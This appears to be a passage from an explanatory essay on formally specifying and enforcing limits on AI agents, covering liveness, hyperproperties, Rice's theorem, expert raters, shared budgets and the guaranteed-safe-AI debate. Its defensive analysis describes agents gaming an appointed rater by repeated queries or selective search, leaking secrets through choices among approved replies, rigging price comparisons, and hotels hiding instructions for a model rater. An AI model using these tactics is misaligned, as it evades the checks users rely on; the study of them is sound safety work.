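| "Make sure the refund arrives" | no record of the past shows that it never will | a deadline |
| "Reveal nothing about my health" | one run doesn't show what other runs would reveal | tracking where the data goes |
| "Run only scripts that can't delete my photos" | no algorithm decides this for every script | keeping the photos out of reach |
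| "Get the best price" | the records lack the offers the agent never saw | the lowest of a fixed set of quotes |
| "Book a suitable hotel" | no agreed formula | the verdict of an appointed expert |
| "Pay only honest sellers" | no tool reports honesty | a register of sellers, or payment on delivery |
| "Spend at most 200 across all our agents" | no single checker has all the records | a fixed share for each agent |

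### Waiting for a refund

Suppose the user returns a chair and tells her agent, "Make sure the refund arrives." After ten days there is no refund, and after a hundred days there is still none, but the shop could always pay tomorrow. This makes the limit a liveness property, like the instruction to pay the invoices. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the definition that researchers still use. In words, it looks like this next to the definition of safety:

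```
safety:    whenever a run breaks P, some finite part at its start
           already rules out P, whatever happens next
liveness:  every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies P
```

They also proved that every property of single runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. If the user adds "and buy nothing else until it does", a monitor can enforce the safety part, the ban on buying, by blocking purchases, but it cannot enforce the liveness part, the arrival of the refund.

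To prove a liveness property, a verifier usually needs a quantity that falls with every step and cannot fall forever, such as the number of invoices left to process. Such a quantity can show that a program will finish its own work. Soteria's plans have no cycles, so each one must end, which is why Dafny could prove Soteria's rule about reading files back. But the refund depends on the shop, and no such quantity in the agent's program can show that the shop will make a decision.

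The best substitute for requiring that a refund eventually arrive is to set a deadline. "The refund arrives by June 30" is a safety property, because if the refund hasn't arrived by the end of that day, the limit has definitely been violated. But a refund on July 2 now counts as a failure, although the user would have been happy with it, and the deadline still doesn't make the shop pay.

A deadline is more useful if software can act when it approaches. In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the Airlock can hold the money until the work is done. Once such a contract with a deadline has started, either the agent proves that it reached the goal and the Airlock pays, or the control routine closes the contract and returns the money. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that one of these procedures starts by the deadline, but not that it finishes, because the bank may fail to complete the transfer.

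If the shop already has the money, the contract can only require a step that the agent's side controls, such as filing a dispute with the card company by July 2. An early deadline leads to disputes with slow but honest shops, and a late one may miss the card company's time limit.

### Secrets and comparisons between runs

"Reveal nothing about my health" causes a different problem, because a message can give away a secret without mentioning it. Suppose a colleague asks to meet on Tuesday, and the user has given the agent access to her medical file. Two programs might answer like this:

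| The medical file contains | Program 1 replies | Program 2 replies |
|---|---|---|
| a hospital appointment on Tuesday | "Tuesday doesn't work" | "Tuesday doesn't work" |
| no appointment | "Tuesday works" | "Tuesday doesn't work" |

Program 2 always refuses because the user teaches on Tuesdays. When there is an appointment, both programs send the same message, so nobody can tell from that run alone that program 1 leaks. They would also need to know what program 1 would have sent if there had been no appointment.

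Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, named this class of limits. An ordinary property divides runs into good and bad ones, and a program obeys it if all its runs are good. A hyperproperty divides whole sets of runs, so whether a program may produce one run can depend on which others it can produce. Their main example is noninterference, the property that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders observe. For a deterministic program, one version is:

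```
for every run t of the program, there is a run t' of the program with
    no secret inputs, and
    the same public inputs and outputs as t
```

A monitor can check "never write to the network after reading a file" on each run separately. It can do the same for "the mean response time in each run is under a second", which is also an ordinary property. But "the mean over all runs is under a second" is a hyperproperty, because a slow run is acceptable only if enough others are fast.

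When a contract leaves a choice to the agent, a hyperproperty that holds for the contract may also fail for a program that follows it. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies the policy that the possible outputs don't depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret bit does only what the original system allowed, yet it reveals the secret every time.

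Approving a list of harmless replies is not enough to protect a secret, because an agent that may answer either "Sounds good" or "Fine by me" can use the choice to signal a diagnosis. A spending cap does not have this weakness. If every possible run of a program stays under the cap, a program limited to some of those runs does too.

Some of these limits can be proved. A verifier can treat two copies of a program as one larger program, give them different medical files, and prove as an invariant that they have sent the same messages so far. Clarkson and Schneider show that invariants work for hyperproperties whose violations always appear in a fixed number of runs, but they did not find a complete method for the rest. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) describes several logics developed since then, with algorithms for model checking and monitoring. But the comparison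 is of little use if a language model reads the medical file. The verifier has to assume that the model's answer could depend on anything in the file, so the two copies may send different messages.

The practical substitute is the label tracking described earlier, which treats everything computed from the medical file as secret. It blocks some harmless messages and misses some leaks. It also protects only the files that have been labeled, while the user asked to keep a subject, her health, private. Her bank statement lists payments to a pharmacy, and her calendar may contain a clinic's address. Someone has to decide which sources contain information about her health, and any source they forget remains unprotected.

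### What no algorithm can decide

The limit "run only scripts that can't delete my photos" has a simple formula: no run of the script deletes a file in /photos. Suppose somebody had a checker that answered this correctly for every script. We could take any program p and give the checker this script:

```
run p, without access to the photos
delete /photos
```

The script deletes the photos if and only if p finishes. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any given program will finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. If we replace the second line with "send the diagnosis", the same argument rules out a perfect checker for leaked secrets.

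Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the argument to every property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text is written. No algorithm can decide such a property for all programs unless all of them have it or none do.

The theorem leaves room for proofs about particular programs, and for checkers that sometimes answer "don't know". Public discussion often overlooks this. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can mathematically ensure that a sufficiently complex AI system never performs an unsafe action. Many popular summaries took this to mean that nobody can design complex AI systems without unintended consequences. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, points out that such a conclusion would also undermine formal verification, a well-established field.

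The verifiers described earlier get around the theorem by refusing some safe programs. An easier way to protect the photos is to deny the script access to /photos, so that nobody needs to analyze its text, but then the user can't run a script that sorts her photos. She could instead grant access and have a monitor block each deletion as the script requests it, since "no photo disappears" is an ordinary safety property at run time. But the script may then stop halfway, with some photos renamed and others not.

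### Comparisons with what the agent didn't do

"Get the best price" compares a purchase with all the purchases the agent could have made instead. If the agent pays p for the chair, the formula is:

```
for every offer o for the same chair that was open at that moment:
    p ≤ price(o)
```

The records contain only the offers the agent looked at, and an agent that earns commission from one shop has a reason not to visit the others. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a query that times out does not show that there was no matching offer, and that an offer a website reports as available may be gone when the agent tries to buy it.

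A checker can enforce a comparison over a fixed list of shops:

```
for every shop s in {A, B, C}:
    the records contain a quote from s that is less than an hour old
    p ≤ quote(s)
```

The user has to choose the list of three shops, because an agent that chose it could pick two expensive shops to make its favorite look cheap. She misses any lower price at a fourth shop and any discount that starts next week. If shop B's website is down, the agent can't buy at all. The rule could treat a timeout as "no offer", but then an agent that prefers shop A could exclude shop B by sending it a badly formed query.

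The limit "change no more than necessary" is harder to state and check. If the user asks the agent to fix an error in a program, the formal requirement is that no smaller change would have fixed it. People first have to agree on how to measure the size of a change, for example in lines or characters. The checker would then have to determine whether each smaller change works, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method for that.

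Instead, software can undo each of the agent's changes in turn and test whether the program still works without it. Ten changes require ten tests. Any change that the program can do without was unnecessary, so far as the tests can show. But this method misses changes that depend on each other. Suppose the agent also renamed a variable that appears in two lines:

| Version | First line | Second line | Works? |
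|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | `total = 150` | `print(total)` | yes |
| Agent's version | `amount = 150` | `print(amount)` | yes |
| First change undone | `total = 150` | `print(amount)` | no |
| Second change undone | `amount = 150` | `print(total)` | no |

Each of the two changes appears necessary when tested alone, although the agent needed neither. Testing every combination of ten changes would catch this, but takes 1,023 tests. Even then, the tests cover only combinations of changes the agent made, so they can't show that a completely different one-line repair would have been enough.

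### Appointing an expert

In a proof-carrying contract, whether a hotel suits a family is a matter for the appointed expert mentioned earlier, which may be a language model, an image model or a human reviewer. Its answers go into the contract's records, and the clause refers to the answer:

```
for every booked hotel h:  rating(h) ≥ 7
```

In the example by Ciliberto and colleagues, the travel agency's agent first tries to book the agency's partner hotel, the Belvedere. The Airlock blocks the booking because the records contain no rating for the hotel. The agent asks the expert for one and gets a 5. It asks again to get a higher rating, but receives the same 5 from the records. It then tries the Aurora, which the expert rates 8, and books a night there for 900 euros.

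The proof establishes only that the expert rated the Aurora at least 7, not that the family will like the hotel. Both the hotel and the agent can exploit this difference. A hotel can write its description to please the expert or, if the expert is a language model, hide an instruction in the description.

The agent can also look for a way to ask the expert again. In the travel contract, the recorded rating applies to the same hotel with the same evidence, so adding one more photo might count as a new question. Suppose one in ten of the expert's ratings for a mediocre hotel is 7 or higher. If the ratings are independent, an agent that asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one it can use.

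Even if each hotel gets only one rating, the agent can still choose among hotels. If the expert overrates 5% of unsuitable hotels, an agent that searches through 100 unsuitable hotels will find about five it may book. The expert's error rate on randomly picked hotels therefore understates the error rate on the hotels that such an agent picks. Ciliberto and colleagues argue more generally that an agent pursuing its own goal within the clauses exploits the differences between those clauses and the intended protection.

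One proposal is to test experts in advance on borderline and misleading examples, fix which evidence they receive, limit repeated requests, and state when new evidence allows a new rating. How well these measures work is an open question that a proof about the ratings can't settle.

"Send nothing offensive" works the same way, with the expert reading each message before it goes out. The verdict depends on who receives the message, because a joke between old friends may offend a stranger. Reading every message also makes the expert another recipient of the user's mail. A human expert may judge better than a model, but would have to approve the agent's actions one by one.

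### Facts that no tool reports

"Pay only honest sellers" looks as easy to write as the rule about Acme, Birch and Dahl:

```
for every payment c:  honest(payee(c))
```

Somebody can add an `honest` field to the records, and the agent can prove that the field is "yes" for every seller it pays. But no tool observes honesty, so the field's value is somebody's guess.

For such records, Ciliberto and colleagues propose choosing a meaning that the source can support. "The hotel confirmed the booking on May 3" remains true if the hotel cancels a week later, whereas "the room is reserved" does not. Similarly, the user could require that a named register listed the seller as verified on the day of payment. Software can check that an entry came from the register, but not that the register was right. Blockchain programs that depend on outside data have the same problem.

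This substitute excludes honest sellers who are too new to be on the register. It also accepts a seller with a good five-year record who has just decided to stop delivering.

Alternatively, the contract can rely less on honesty by having the Airlock hold the payment until the courier's records show a delivery. But those records don't show what was in the parcel, so a seller could send a box of old newspapers. Requiring the contents to match the description would again need an expert, perhaps one that examines photos of the opened parcel.

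### Limits shared by several agents

A family might say, "All our agents together may spend at most 200 euros a month." The formula for this limit adds up every agent's payments, which is no harder than adding up one agent's. But each agent may use a different bank and checker, so no single checker has the total.

This also affects what an agent can prove. The checker for the first agent must treat the second agent's payments as outside changes, and an accurate tool model must include them. If the second agent may spend any amount at any time, the first can't prove that even a one-euro payment is safe, even when neither has spent anything yet. To prove its own payments safe, each agent therefore needs a guarantee about what the other will do.

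The simplest promise is to stay within a fixed share. If two agents may spend 100 euros each, each agent's checker enforces that agent's cap and relies on the other checker to do the same. This is *rely-guarantee reasoning*, which Ciliberto and colleagues use to combine tools whose models different people have verified.

Fixed shares waste money that the family meant to make available. If the first agent has spent all of its 100 euros and the second only 20, the family still has 80 euros left, but the first agent can't pay a bill for 30. The checkers could move part of a share, as long as they lower one before they raise the other:

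| Step | First agent's share | Second agent's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| The second checker gives up 30 | 100 | 70 | 170 |
| The first checker receives the 30 | 130 | 70 | 200 |

If the steps were reversed, the shares would briefly add up to 230 euros. If the message between the two steps is lost, 30 euros are unavailable, but the cap holds. If the message arrives twice, the first checker might raise its share twice, to 160 euros, so every transfer needs an identifier, as payments do.

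A ledger shared by all the agents would avoid the waste. But every bank and wallet would have to check it before each payment, and no agent could pay while the ledger was unreachable. Competing companies would also have to agree on who runs it.

Limits over several months raise the same issue when each month has its own contract. A cap of 2,400 euros a year needs a running total that is carried from one contract to the next. Ciliberto and colleagues note that a contract can express such limits if its records include the relevant history. Somebody other than the agent therefore has to carry over the total, which should be the reserved total because late charges may still arrive.

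Shares work less well for secrets. Suppose one agent tells a colleague of the user that she will be at 12 Linden Street on Tuesday, and another agent tells the same colleague that she can't eat before noon that day. Neither message reveals much alone, but if 12 Linden Street is a hospital, together they suggest that she is having an operation. A checker with access to only one agent's messages can't detect this, and a checker with access to everything would have more information about the user than either agent.

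Proof-Carrying Contracts covers one agent under one contract. Its developers leave agents that share resources, and subcontracts between agents, to a second paper.

### Harm to people outside the contract

A contract enforces only the limits written into it. If a user who wants to harass somebody leaves the list of recipients open and sets the message limit at 10,000, the agent can still produce valid proofs that it stays within these terms.

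Reliable enforcement can make harmful agreements easier to keep. Suppose two shops agree never to sell a chair for less than 50 euros. Such cartels are often unstable, because each shop gains by secretly charging less. If both shops' agents run under a contract that rejects any sale below 50 euros, neither can undercut the other. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that binding commitments can support harmful coordination and make threats more credible. They suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for certain contracts, and restricting which resources and operations an Airlock offers.

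The company that runs the checker could add clauses that users can't remove, such as a bank's list of blocked accounts or a mail provider's daily maximum, and the checker would enforce them along with the user's own limits. But the company would have to describe the harm in advance, and a malicious user can go to a company with fewer rules or run an agent with no checker. Ciliberto and colleagues' framework doesn't determine which agreements to permit, which they regard as a question for institutions.

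Harm can also arise when nobody intends it. Suppose two restaurants have 40 tables each, and 40 users haven't decided where to eat on Saturday. Each user lets an agent hold up to two tables, provided that it cancels one by six o'clock. Every agent books a table at both restaurants and cancels one at six. Every agent satisfies its contract at every moment. But the restaurants turned other guests away all week because they were fully booked for Saturday, and now half of their 80 tables are empty.

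None of the 40 contracts mentions the restaurants' losses, and no user's checker has a record of the other bookings. The restaurants do see the total, and because bookings pass through their own system, they could demand a deposit or refuse to hold tables for agents. People who breathe dirtier air or pay higher rents because of many small decisions by agents have no such system, and no contract requires their consent.

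### Can anyone specify safety?

Some researchers want to prove much broader statements about AI systems than "spends at most 200 euros". In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose combining a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that connects the two. In one of their examples, a machine synthesizes DNA, and the verifier would establish for any sequence that the "risk of harmful applications remains below a conservatively specified bound". The argument for proofs is strongest when there is a capable adversary, who will search for cases the tests left out.

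In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that such a proof needs a complete specification of harm. A DNA sequence can cause harm as the genome of a new virus or when somebody inserts it into a human cell, and a specification would have to cover these and all other routes. Misinformation is even harder to specify because a genuine photo can mislead people when it appears out of context, so forbidding false content isn't enough. A chatbot's developer also can't know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, or whose beliefs it will affect. Dickson concludes that we won't get strong guarantees for most of the threats that matter most.

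Hatfield-Dodds is similarly sceptical about the biological case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Biologists don't know what much of our genetic material does, and he likens the knowledge needed for such proofs to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

A critical reply published with Dickson's essay argues that the essay attacks a broader claim than the proposals need. Nobody has to define harm to build a synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a chip that works only in certain places. The reply is right that these limits are much easier to state. For example, software can compare each requested sequence with a fixed list of pathogens. But a list that substitutes for the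 broader limit misses unknown threats, such as a virus that somebody designs next year, which is the case Dickson is most concerned about.

Later work on agents has mostly taken the narrow approach. Moon and Varshney's proofs cover only actions that cross the boundary between the agent and the outside world. They argue that the most serious failures of agents, including stolen data, irreversible payments, destroyed files and tampering with the systems that monitor the agent, have to cross that boundary. Their guarantees, like those of Sistla and colleagues, do not cover harm in the content of permitted actions.

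Ciliberto and colleagues place their contracts in the tradition of guaranteed safe AI, but they model only the quantities that appear in a given contract. For a travel budget, these are reservations, fees and prices, and nobody has to describe the traveler's body or mind. This answers part of Dickson's objection by showing that a useful specification can be small. It doesn't help with the DNA machine or the misleading photo, because nobody has managed to specify the harm in those cases.
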